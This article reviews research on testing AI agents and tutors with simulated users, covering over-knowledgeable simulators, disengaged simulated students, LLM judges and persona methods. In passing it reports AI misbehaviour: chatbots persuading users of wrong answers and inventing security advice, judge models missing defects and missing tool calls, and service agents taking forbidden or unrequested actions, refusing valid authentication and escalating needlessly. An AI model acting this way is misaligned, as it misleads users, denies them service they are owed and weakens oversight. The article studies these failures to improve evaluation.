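### Telling a model to know less

Telling a model to act ignorant does not work very well. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six language models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils got 69% of the questions right, while the models got 96% to 99%. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by making the model first pick out a limited number of facts from the text and then answer from those facts alone.

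A model's knowledge can also leak into tasks that have no right answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users' ratings of real items with their ratings of similar invented ones. A user who knows nothing about either should rate them about the same, but some real items got different ratings even when the prompt told the model to ignore what it knew.

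Too much knowledge may also explain why GPT-6 Luna corrected beliefs it was supposed to hold. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a mistaken belief, while real users who replied did so 12.2% of the time. In a separate trial, prompting Luna to rely only on knowledge the user had shown reduced its pushback in such cases from 56.6% to 41.3%, still far above the human rate. The prompt made almost no difference when the chatbot wrongly contradicted the user.

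People seem to need outside feedback to learn that a chatbot is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right, 38%. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the wrong chatbot 21% of the time and the right one 67%. The questions were deliberately hard and the chatbot was trying to persuade, so 48% is not an estimate for everyday use. But many people who ask for medical or legal advice get no timely feedback, while a simulated user that recognises errors from its own knowledge behaves as if it had received some.

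### Gaps written into the script

Testers can instead decide in advance what the simulated user fails to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning. The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. In one version, the patient follows a fixed script and mentions the skipped injection in the third message, whatever the chatbot has asked. All three chatbots then recognised the danger.

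In the other version, a language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of six conversations before the script disclosed the skipped insulin. It came up in none of the three where the chatbot had instructions to ask the most urgent questions before giving advice. This failure to ask had not been visible with the fixed script. The chatbots did better with a patient whose sore calf could have been a blood clot, and learned about a recent long car ride in all six conversations.

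This method covers only gaps the tester thought of, and its simulated patient still answers correctly when asked the right question. A real patient who thinks of diabetes as a "sugar problem" might say no when asked about chronic illness.

A vague persona doesn't give a simulated user realistic gaps either. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tend to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, while real patients with the same overall severity have some symptoms and not others. An agent that assumes a symptom without asking would therefore rarely be wrong when tested on these simulated patients. Giving the simulator a real patient's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the natural variation in interviews.

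*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tracks what the simulated user knows. For each concept, the user is in one of four states: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly understanding it or knowing it well. The user can't bring up a concept it is unaware of, and can't master one before understanding those it builds on. In a comparison with 705 human sessions, the simulator agreed with people in 73% to 74% of the clearer cases about which of two chatbots or teaching styles was better. However, none of the four states is a confident false belief, so the simulator can't represent a user who has just accepted a wrong answer.

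### When the scorer sees more than the user

One could reply that the user doesn't need to notice a failure if someone else reads the whole conversation. The simulated customer in the desk lamp exchange approved the wrong lamp, but the scoring program still caught the mistake. A separate scorer is better than relying on simulated users' own verdicts, since simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones, as Liu and colleagues found.

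A scorer can catch failures the user does not notice when it can check the answer. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give computer security advice, participants did not question advice that the chatbot had made up, but the researchers discovered it when they read the logs. The simulated patients in *SIM-UT* stated their symptoms before playing them down, so anyone with medical training could see that the chatbot should not have withdrawn its advice. Checking some answers requires a source outside the conversation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of a drug dose that the scorer has to compare with current prescribing information, and recommends scorers that can look such things up.

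A language model acting as the scorer often misses even checkable mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model in a live service that missed most of the defects people found by reading every transcript. This was partly because the judge scored one reply at a time, so it could not detect that a reply contradicted something from three turns earlier. The service's pass-or-fail decision also ignored the problems the judge did note. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read only transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations that fixed rules had found in the system's logs. Showing the judge those logs did not help in the subset where the researchers tried it. Testers should therefore use fixed rules for any check that can be written as a rule.

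Reading the transcript doesn't reveal the failure when the decisive fact never came up in the conversation. If the vomiting patient doesn't mention diabetes and the chatbot doesn't ask, the transcript contains sensible advice for food poisoning. A careful scorer might object that the chatbot should have asked about existing illnesses, but couldn't know that this patient was in danger.

Testers also cannot rely on a judge model to report that something is missing. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) asked three models whether an agent's step was a mistake, using records that left out some of the agent's tool calls. The models could answer that they were unable to decide, but their responses did not identify the missing calls. When they saw the record only up to the step in question, one model flagged 2 of 30 mistaken steps, compared with 20 after the researchers restored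 the calls. Another flagged 22 of the 30 mistaken steps but also 23 of 30 comparison steps, so its answers did not help distinguish the two groups until the researchers restored the calls.

Simulated tests are better than logs of real use for finding these failures, because the logs don't show what users left out. In a simulated test, the tester wrote the patient's history and can show it to the scorer, who can then mark a conversation as a failure whenever the diabetes stayed hidden.

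The scorer still can't see what a person concluded from the conversation. If Bean and colleagues had passed every conversation in which the chatbot named a relevant condition, 66% to 73% would have passed, about twice the share of participants who named one themselves. The researchers found this gap only because they asked participants for an answer afterwards. A tester can ask a simulated user the same question, but the answer may come from the model's own medical knowledge rather than from the conversation.

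With people, it also helps to record what they do. Some participants in the computer security study rated their trust in the chatbot as very low but still followed its bad advice. One of them opened two firewall ports, then said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely.

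## Disengaged students in tests of AI tutors

Like someone who asks a chatbot about firewall ports, a student who is learning new material may not know enough to notice a bad answer. This makes students unusually hard to simulate, because a simulated student must start out not knowing something the language model behind it almost certainly knows. If the tutor explains it well, the simulated student should then learn it at a believable speed. Students may also stop trying, and they often stay in the session anyway because it is part of the school day.

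Success is also harder to define for a tutor than for a shop's agent, which has done its job if it exchanges the lamp without any effort from the customer. A tutor that solves the exercise for the student hasn't succeeded, even if the answer is right. A good test therefore needs some students who only want the answer, not just simulated students who work patiently through every hint.

### Gaming, wheel-spinning and off-task behaviour

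Researchers looked for signs of disengagement in the logs of learning software long before language models. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (Meng and Lin, 2026) draws on that work to define three kinds of behaviour. Students who game the system try to get the answer without working it out, by guessing quickly or running through the hints. Students who wheel-spin attempt the same skill again and again without mastering it. Off-task students are doing something unrelated to the lesson.

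| Behaviour | Rule for the logs | Tutor failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | A wrong answer in under 2 seconds, or a request for the final hint (which gives the answer) on the first attempt, or at least three hints in five consecutive steps with response times under 30 seconds | Handing over the answer, or treating a lucky guess as understanding |
| Wheel-spinning | More than ten attempts at a skill without three correct answers in a row, or more than eight attempts with under 35% correct | Repeating an explanation that has already failed |
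| Off-task | A gap of 5 to 30 minutes within a session | Carrying on as if the student had been there all along |

A session counts as engaged if it has no gaming or wheel-spinning and less than 10% off-task behaviour. Sessions with overlapping or unclear patterns count as mixed, which makes five states in all.

Meng and Lin applied the rules to four public collections of logs. Gaming appeared in 7.4% of sessions in ASSISTments09, the main collection, 3.9% in ASSISTments12 and 31.2% in Eedi. Wheel-spinning appeared in 1.9% of ASSISTments09 sessions and in none from ASSISTments12 or Eedi. The fourth collection, EdNet-KT1, doesn't record whether answers were correct, so they could measure only off-task behaviour there (3.4%). These differences probably reflect the software as much as the students. For example, students can't make ten attempts at a skill if the site asks only a few questions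 about it.

The rules also can't tell why a student behaved as they did. A student who asks for three hints in a row may want the answer without doing the work, or may be lost. To check the labels, two people independently sorted 100 ASSISTments09 sessions using summaries of response times, hints and attempts. They agreed on 84 sessions, and the rules gave the same label for 68 of those. In 12 of the 16 mismatches, the rules had labeled the session as gaming. The coders accepted only nine of the 21 gaming labels, a precision of 0.43, and called seven of the others wheel-spinning.

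With so few sessions, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 63%. Even the top of that range would be a problem, because a tutor should hold back from a student who is fishing for the answer but do more for one who is stuck. If developers reward a tutor for refusing hints to every student labelled as gaming, it may learn to refuse hints to students who need them.

### Simulating the five states

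Meng and Lin built three simulators that generate a session step by step, including correctness, hints and response times. V1 is GPT-4o with a prompt that describes the intended state. V2 adds three similar real sessions to the prompt. Some of these sessions may also appear in the evaluation data, so Meng and Lin treat V2's results as exploratory. For V3, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 38,039 examples from ASSISTments09.

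They tested how much the instruction matters by running V3 in two versions. One always told it to act as an engaged student, and the other named the intended state. Naming the state reduced the difference between the simulated and real rates of correct answers from 0.54 to 0.20 when the student was meant to be gaming, and from 0.51 to 0.18 when it was meant to be wheel-spinning. An engaged simulated student is therefore a very poor substitute for either, and even the right instruction leaves an error of about 20 percentage points. The rules selected the real gaming sessions used in this comparison, so many of them may show students who were stuck rather than gaming.

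V3's response times were much closer to real ones than V1's, but its five states were hard to tell apart. A classifier identified the intended state from the simulated behaviour 76.2% of the time for V1 but only 30.4% for V3, compared with 20% for guessing. The rules define the states by measurable behaviour, so real sessions should be fairly easy to sort. V3 seems to have often done something else when told to game the system. A tester who wants to know how a tutor handles gaming may therefore be better off with V1, even though its response times are less realistic.

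### Why the ranking of tutors did not change

Five AI tutors then taught the simulated students: GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each tutor had 40 ten-turn sessions with students in each state, and there were 1,000 sessions in total. GPT-4o-mini rated the tutors' relevance, their step-by-step support and how well they re-engaged the student. Meng and Lin combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

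The tutors came out in the same order with engaged and disengaged students. Meng and Lin measured this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a tutor's two ranks and $n$ is the number of tutors. If no tutor changes place, $\rho$ is 1, however much the scores move. Imagine that one tutor drops from 0.80 to 0.60 with disengaged students and another from 0.70 to 0.55. The first is still ahead, although it lost more. A stable ranking may help a school choose between tutors, but it doesn't show whether the best one can cope with a student who has stopped trying.

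Meng and Lin warn that a stable ranking can hide such differences, but scores in their own test changed by only about 0.01 to 0.03, less than the 0.10 they had set beforehand as the smallest meaningful difference. They report only this range, not each tutor's score in each state, so it is unclear, for example, which tutor did worst with wheel-spinning students.

The tutors may be good with disengaged students, but the article doesn't specify which simulator was used, and if it was V3, the simulated students behaved nearly the same in every state. The scoring model may also have missed real differences. Its relevance ratings initially correlated with people's at only 0.33, which rose to 0.61 after Meng and Lin rewrote the criterion. The model also overrated tutors slightly more with disengaged students than with engaged ones, which would hide part of any real drop. When Claude-3.5-Haiku scored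 200 of the conversations instead, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.80, so changing the scorer affected the ranking more than changing the students did.

### Real and simulated replies to the same tutor

Logs of clicks and answers contain no conversation, so they can't show whether a simulated student talks like a real one. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped British middle-school students with a maths problem. At each student turn, the researchers gave a simulator the conversation so far and compared the message it generated with the student's real one.

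They sorted messages into five dialogue acts: answering a maths question, saying "I don't understand", asking for information, acknowledging the tutor and going off topic. They also checked whether the real and simulated students' answers were both right or both wrong, and whether the simulated student made the same mistakes as the real one.

| Simulated student | Same dialogue act | Same correctness | Same mistake |
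|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning before it replies | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the real student's behaviour | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real dialogues | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

The simulator in the third row was given a summary of the whole dialogue, including the part still to come, but it still reproduced fewer than one in five mistakes. A tutor that can't recognise common misconceptions could do well with any of these simulated students, because they rarely have those misconceptions.

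Low scores don't prove that the simulated students were unrealistic, because the same child might make a different mistake on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the highest achievable score. The frequency of each kind of message is better evidence that they were unrealistic. The prompted models answered correctly too often, asked too many questions, and too rarely said that they didn't understand, acknowledged the tutor or went off topic. When given an example dialogue to imitate, they averaged 10.89 words per message, compared with 4.11 for real students.

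Training fixed some of these problems and overcorrected the rest. The trained model averaged only 2.28 words per message and hardly ever asked for information. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest this is because it always produced the most likely text, and most replies from real students are three words or fewer. This is a serious weakness for testing, since the hardest moments for a tutor often come after a student says something unusual.

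The researchers also tried to measure learning. A separate model estimated the student's mastery of each skill from the dialogue, and they compared how this estimate changed after the real message and after the simulated one. On this comparison, the trained simulator scored 0.88 out of 1 and the prompted ones between 0.81 and 0.84. These scores are much weaker evidence than the other results because the mastery estimates were poor at predicting whether the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly. Their AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two outcomes, was 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

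### What teachers noticed

Teachers who have worked with simulated students tend to find them too willing to keep trying. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored students played by GPT-3.5, in an average of 35 conversations each. Ten found the simulated students rather attentive. Eight said some of their real students give up or go quiet when stuck, which the simulated ones didn't do ("There was always a reattempt," one said).

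The simulated students also wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, while real students contribute 12% to 34%. The figures for real students come from classrooms and language lessons, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

A simulated student can keep trying without making progress. Teachers rated 21% of the 2,861 conversations in the full data set as untypical of a sixth-grade student. These conversations were longer, and the student overcame the confusion in 43% of them, compared with 83% of the typical ones. In many of their written comments, the teachers complained of repetition. A stuck simulated student seems to repeat its wrong solution, where a child might fall silent. Testers who kept only the conversations that teachers found realistic would throw out many in which the tutor failed.

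Prompting simulated students to act disengaged helps, but their engagement may not respond to better teaching. *TutorUp*, a system by Pan, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), lets novice tutors practise on groups of GPT-4o students who start out bored, tired or unsure of themselves. Two of its 16 users found the students "too smart" and lacking in complexity, while another thought they were too slow at simple maths. Some users followed the system's advice and saw no improvement in the students' engagement. Experienced tutors who read the transcripts agreed that training with the system led to more appropriate teaching strategies, but found no significant increase in the students' engagement. Pan and colleagues had let the language model decide when a student would re-engage. If its decisions don't depend on the teaching, a test that measures engagement won't show which tutor is better.

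A student that always responds to good advice wouldn't be realistic either. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) trained separate simulators on individual learners' records. In chess, these predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for a prompted GPT-5.4. They also scored 0.91 for responsiveness to guidance, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4. But this score measures how readily the simulator adopts the move the tutor is steering towards, so a student who accepted every correction would get full marks and a wheel-spinning one would score badly. A language model wrote the chess guidance for the study, so there is no record of how often the real players would have followed it.

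### Students who never open the tutor

All these simulated students reply when the tutor writes to them. In a survey of 102 volunteer tutors in Mexico, Pan and colleagues found that disengagement also includes students who don't answer or don't come to class.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a large trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two school years, randomly chosen grades used it during compulsory remedial maths sessions. In the second year, for which the researchers had message records, 96% of students tried the tutor at least once. But the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

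A test that starts with a student's message leaves out the other 83% of those sessions, in which the student doesn't send one. Suppose a new version of the tutor helped an extra 30 in 100 simulated students correct a mistake. If it worked equally well for real students who asked, it would help in about an extra five in 100 of the median student's sessions with a mistake ($0.17 \times 30 \approx 5$). Making the tutor easier to reach may not raise that number. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and the share of sessions with a message didn't detectably change. The Star-Telegram reports that Sal Khan, the website's founder, compares the tutor to someone who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help.

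LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students also made little use of another AI tutoring programme. They averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

The students who did write to Khanmigo often behaved like the disengaged students in the logs. According to Chalkbeat, many sent off-topic messages or tried to get it to give them the answer. A column about the trial by Oreopoulos and Low reports that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. This is plausible, but the trial had no version that gave answers freely, so it can't show how many students left for that reason. A simulated test would probably miss this effect, because its simulated students keep working through the hints.

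### Whether anyone learned

The maths scores of Khanmigo's students rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year relative to those of students in the other grades. Oreopoulos and Low would expect about the same gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. Many students in the comparison group also used practice software, so the trial can't isolate the tutor's contribution.

Students' performance while using an AI tutor can overstate how much they have learned. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. In a smaller trial in the same Tennessee district, help from an AI tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but the effect on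 a test one week later was small and imprecisely estimated.

A tester could give simulated students a later test as well, but the language model behind them could probably have passed it before the lesson. Meng and Lin accept that their simulated sessions don't measure learning. Most other research on AI tutors doesn't measure it either. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, ten measured whether people learned anything, and one of those ten tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new material or still remembered it later.

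Adak and colleagues recommend checking whether simulated students respond to different kinds of help as real students do. To check whether the help affects learning in the same way, researchers would need data from real students who received different kinds of help and later took a test without the tutor. Few studies have collected such data.

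## Whether more lifelike simulated users reproduce the same failures

Simulated students keep trying for too long, and simulated customers are often too patient and too clear. The obvious fix is to make simulated users more like people. A developer can judge the result by its fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user's messages and behaviour resemble those of people, or by its outcome calibration, which is how closely an agent's successes and failures with simulated users match those with people. Even if simulated users act like people, agents may not fail with them as they do with people, so high fidelity does not guarantee good calibration.

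A simulated user that imitated people perfectly would reproduce the same failures. If, at every point in every conversation, it were exactly as likely as a person with the same task to write any given message or to leave, the agent would have the same conversations equally often with both, so its failures would match too. But small errors add up over a conversation. If the simulated user's probabilities differ from a person's by a total variation distance of 0.05 at each of eight turns, the distributions of whole conversations can differ by up to $1-0.95^8$, or about 0.34, and the failure rates by up to about 34 percentage points.

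Fidelity scores also measure too little to support the argument. They usually compare features such as message length or politeness over whole conversations, but the outcome may depend on whether the user approves the wrong lamp in a single reply. A stilted simulated user that approved the wrong lamp as often as people do would be more useful for testing than one that matched people in everything else, but it would get a much lower score.

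Researchers have tried at least four ways to make simulated users more lifelike.

### Training on real users' messages

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM, a model that predicts the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. They had GPT-4o summarise the user's goal in general terms for each of 343,951 WildChat conversations. They then trained UserLM, a small Llama model, to write each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker after the chatbot's last reply.

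UserLM was much better than a prompted GPT-4o at acting as a user. On a separate collection of real chats, it scored 63.5 out of 100 for ending conversations where people had ended them, while GPT-4o scored 1.4. In another test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the chatbot said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. UserLM avoided answering 94% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, which tended to return to the assistant's role.

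The researchers then had both simulators bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o. The assistant's average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people bring the same tasks to GPT-4o, so it could be too low. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added its own demands, such as that a function be called "rabbit". A scoring program that calls the function by its original name would then reject a correct solution. People leave things out and add demands too, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so as often.

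### Profiles from real chats

The second method instructs a general-purpose model to imitate a real person's habits. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn the WildChat histories of 7,275 users into profiles. Each profile contains up to 15 commands with examples from the user's own messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people".

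The examples matter because language models tend to exaggerate instructions about behaviour, which Zhu and colleagues call "Directive Amplification". When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. The original τ-bench instructions about mood more than doubled the average length of GPT-5-mini's messages, from 514 to 1,218 characters. This exaggeration makes test scores hard to compare, because different models play the same angry customer differently.

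Removing these instructions raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks by 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points with all six simulators tested. Exaggeration can't fully explain this, because the increase was largest with GPT-4o, whose wording the instructions had hardly changed. A language model had separated the mood from the task in each instruction, and this rewriting may also have made some tasks easier.

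In chats about everyday topics, the profiles clearly improved fidelity. A language model compared simulated and real conversations on five aspects of behaviour, and the share it judged to match rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. On τ-bench, adding profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points in the airline domain and 3.5 in retail. The change varied widely between simulators, from an increase of 7.3 points to a drop of 15.5. The largest drop came with gpt-oss-20b, which Zhu and colleagues describe as ignoring the persona instructions. If so, the profiles can't have caused that drop. Without this model, the average drop shrinks to 1.1 points in retail but grows to 5.3 in the airline domain.

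Zhu and colleagues present the lower success rates as realistic friction and give three examples of how a profile causes failures:

- A terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", without naming the two it meant, and the agent cancelled four.
- A customer who wanted compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent took this as a request to cancel.
- The instructions told a customer to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

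The first two failures could easily happen with real users. In the third, the simulated user broke its instructions, so the failure is not evidence about the agent.

### Personas that evolve

Researchers can also search automatically for personas that look human. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues' *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this with a method called PPol, short for Persona Policies. A program writes several personas for each task, and simulated users with these personas talk to an agent. A classifier then estimates how human each conversation looks from 19 features, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. A second score rewards sets of personas that together cover the range of real users. A language model edits the program, keeps the versions that score well and repeats.

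The program began with general traits such as terseness and ended with specific instructions, such as answering only one requested field at a time. In a blind test, people judged 80.4% of the PPol users to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of the plain simulator's users.

Chopra and colleagues also trained one agent on conversations that included PPol users and another only on conversations with plain simulated users. In 239 live chats with recruited participants, the agent trained with PPol users succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. If each agent had about half the chats, chance alone could explain the difference. If the difference is real, it fits with Suh, Raj and colleagues' *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which found that more realistic simulated users train better assistants. But simulated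 users that are good for training may not be good for predicting failures, because an agent can learn a lot from unusual users even if the failures they cause are far more common in training than in real service.

### A direct test of the failures

Kantharuban and Mueller compared these three methods with their own, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), which converts a conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers representing how the user behaved. A small language model turns the numbers into written instructions, and the system adds eight short examples from similar users. Any language model can then follow this description. In replay, CUE describes the person who originally attempted the task. In sampling, it generates a new list of numbers similar to those of users in its training data. That data included records of conversations but not whether an agent had succeeded.

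The human data consists of 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Kantharuban and Mueller had the same agent serve simulated users and sorted the failures into 16 causes. Three are the user's fault: stopping too early, abandoning the assigned identity or task, and other mistakes such as invented constraints. One covers problems with the test itself, such as running out of turns. The other 12 are the agent's:

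- **Information and identity:** revealing another customer's data, ignoring available information, or refusing to identify a customer who has given enough details (an authentication deadlock).
- **Advice:** misstating the policy or leaving out some of the customer's options.
- **Actions:** using a wrong tool argument or the wrong payment method, acting too early, doing something forbidden or unrequested, or not acting after the customer has confirmed.
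- **Escalation:** needlessly transferring the customer to a human colleague.

The last column of the table below is the total variation distance from the human failure mix, counting only failures caused by the agent. The results for RealUserSim, UserLM and CUE are from their sampled versions.

| Simulated user | Agent's success rate | Share of failures caused by the user | Distance from human mix |
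|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini, no persona | 70% | 29% | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol | 39% | 53% | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, RealUserSim | 56% | 59% | 0.27 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE | 71% | 31% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no persona | 40% | 9% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol | 27% | 88% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, RealUserSim | 30% | 84% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, CUE | 73% | 15% | 0.28 |
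| UserLM | 22% | 75% | 0.31 |
| *People* | *61%* | *21%* | – |

PPol did worst on the failure mix with both GPT and Gemini, although its users seemed much more human than the plain simulator's. A language model that had to pick the human from a real and a simulated conversation detected PPol less often than the plain simulator with both models. At least for these methods, more lifelike users did not bring better calibration.

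CUE came closest to the human mix with both models, but its advantage is uncertain. With GPT, its 95% interval (0.15 to 0.32) overlaps the interval for no persona (0.20 to 0.37). The advantage disappears in replay, where CUE had a description of the actual participant but its distances, 0.25 with GPT and 0.35 with Gemini, were about the same as with no persona. If CUE were capturing the habits that lead to particular failures, replay should have helped at least as much as sampling.

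There may also be little room to improve on 0.18. The published rates imply only about 100 agent-caused failures with people, spread over several categories, so even a perfect simulator would probably differ from the human results by about 0.1 to 0.15 by chance.

The 40% success rate that Kantharuban and Mueller report for Gemini without a persona looks wrong. They report the same rate for Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, but over three runs, the agent failed with both the participant and plain Llama in 347 pairs of conversations, and with both the participant and plain Gemini in only 212. The number for plain GPT, which had a 70% success rate, was 196. Gemini's true rate is therefore probably closer to 70% too, in which case CUE, at 73%, didn't bring the success rate any closer to the 61% with human participants.

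### Which failures appear too often

The table shows the clearest distortion in failures that the user causes. People caused 21% of the failures in their conversations, while UserLM caused 75% and PPol on Gemini caused 88%. For example, UserLM sometimes gave item numbers that didn't exist, so the agent had nothing to exchange. Plain Gemini caused too few, at 9%.

Kantharuban and Mueller single out two of the agent's own failures, authentication deadlocks and needless escalation, whose shares differ between simulated and human users. Both depend on how the user behaves. In the deadlock described earlier, the customer never typed the surname separately. A simulated user that introduces itself with its full name can't trigger this failure, while one told to answer one field at a time may trigger it too often.

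Escalation depends more on how the user responds to a refusal. In one conversation, the agent correctly explained that it could no longer move a refund to a gift card. The customer replied that this wasn't fair and asked again, and the agent transferred them to a colleague instead of repeating the policy. A customer who accepts the first refusal will never expose this weakness, and a persona that always pushes back will make it look more common than it is.

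### How a more human persona can worsen the match

One reason is that playing the persona can distract the model from the task. The prompt in RealUserSim gives the writing style "HIGHEST priority", and a model that concentrates on sounding terse may leave out the order number for a return. Human participants can be terse too, but they still know what they are trying to return. A reader who judges only whether the messages sound human may not notice the missing number, especially since people also forget things.

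Another reason is that a plain simulated user's errors can offset each other. Suppose its clear requests raise the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points compared with people, while its own mistakes lower it by 12. The result is only 3 points too high. A persona that makes the requests realistically vague but leaves the mistakes in place will make the result 12 points too low, so the test becomes less accurate even though the simulated user is more lifelike. This could be one reason why Zhou and colleagues' more cautious prompt increased the error in success rates. Chen's instruction that a simulated sales customer may lose interest worked better on average, but Chen tested it only on single replies.

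The source of the persona also matters. Someone may write quite differently to a shop that owes them money than to ChatGPT when asking it to shorten a caption, so a faithful copy of their ChatGPT style could be wrong for customer service.

Simulated users can interact with an assistant much as people do and still end up with different results. In a test by Kantharuban and Mueller, simulated users wrote documents with an assistant, and a language model graded both the interaction and the finished document from 1 to 10. With RealUserSim on GPT, the interaction grades differed from those of the matching human sessions by 1.39 points on average, within the range for two people on the same task (0.87 to 1.50). The document grades differed by 5.80 points, compared with 0.85 to 1.48 for two people. CUE reduced the document difference to 2.21 points, which is still outside the human range.

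The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Kantharuban and Mueller adapted them to their own test system, and in the one PPol conversation they print in detail, the stored persona belonged to a different customer, who wanted an airline refund. Such mismatches, if common, could explain many of PPol's user errors. In replay, RealUserSim was also given no examples, to avoid leaking the participant's own words, while CUE had eight examples from other users. The results are good evidence that a persona can make calibration worse, but weaker evidence about which method is best.

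### The same failure in the same conversation

A simulator could reproduce the overall mix of failures but put them in the wrong conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore looked at pairs in which the agent was to blame for failing with both the participant and the simulated user, and checked whether the cause was the same. CUE with GPT had the best F1 score averaged over the categories, 0.24 out of 1 (interval 0.15 to 0.31, 70 pairs). With no persona, the score was 0.16.

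This agreement is weak, but the highest achievable score is probably well below 1, because two people with the same task often make different mistakes. Measuring how well the three participants who attempted each task agree with one another would give a realistic target.

In one task, CUE's simulated user repeated a participant's mistake in one of three runs. The task was to exchange some earbuds for the cheapest other pair in the same order with the right water resistance. The participant told the agent to pick the cheapest option, without mentioning the order. The agent proposed a cheaper pair from the shop's catalogue and the participant accepted, so the task failed. In the matching run, the simulated user first mentioned that the pair had to come from the order, but then approved the catalogue pair. Its persona contained nothing about earbuds but included short approvals such as "that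 works", which may have made the simulated user quicker to agree. Without a persona, the simulated user chose the correct pair in all three runs.

In the run that Kantharuban and Mueller print, RealUserSim also failed this task, but because it gave an order number that didn't exist. Comparing only whether each run succeeded would count this as agreement with the participant.

All these comparisons depend on labels from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which picked one main cause for each failure. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels and corrected only one label in the last batch. That is reassuring, but people who see a plausible label first may accept it even if they wouldn't have chosen it themselves. The study also tested only one AI agent, in customer service, so it can't show whether a well-calibrated simulator would rank several agents correctly. The human users were recruited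 participants, so a simulator could reproduce the failures seen with them and still miss those involving customers who give up.

### A simulated developer that follows its instructions

Many tests check their simulated users without comparing outcomes. For *AgentHabit* (2026), three annotators rated 74 messages for naturalness and consistency, and for *VISTA*, two graduate students rated human-likeness, coherence and whether the user kept to its goal. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) checks whether a persona affects the simulated user's decisions as well as its writing. Those decisions are closer to what determines an agent's success, but the check still doesn't include a comparison with the agent's failures.

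*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) is an especially clear example of validating simulated users by how faithfully they follow instructions. The benchmark turns 500 real software problems into conversations. The simulated developer has the full problem report but opens with a short request that leaves out important details, so the coding agent has to ask for them. Before sending a reply, the simulated developer checks it for invented facts and for claims to have done things it can't do, such as running code.

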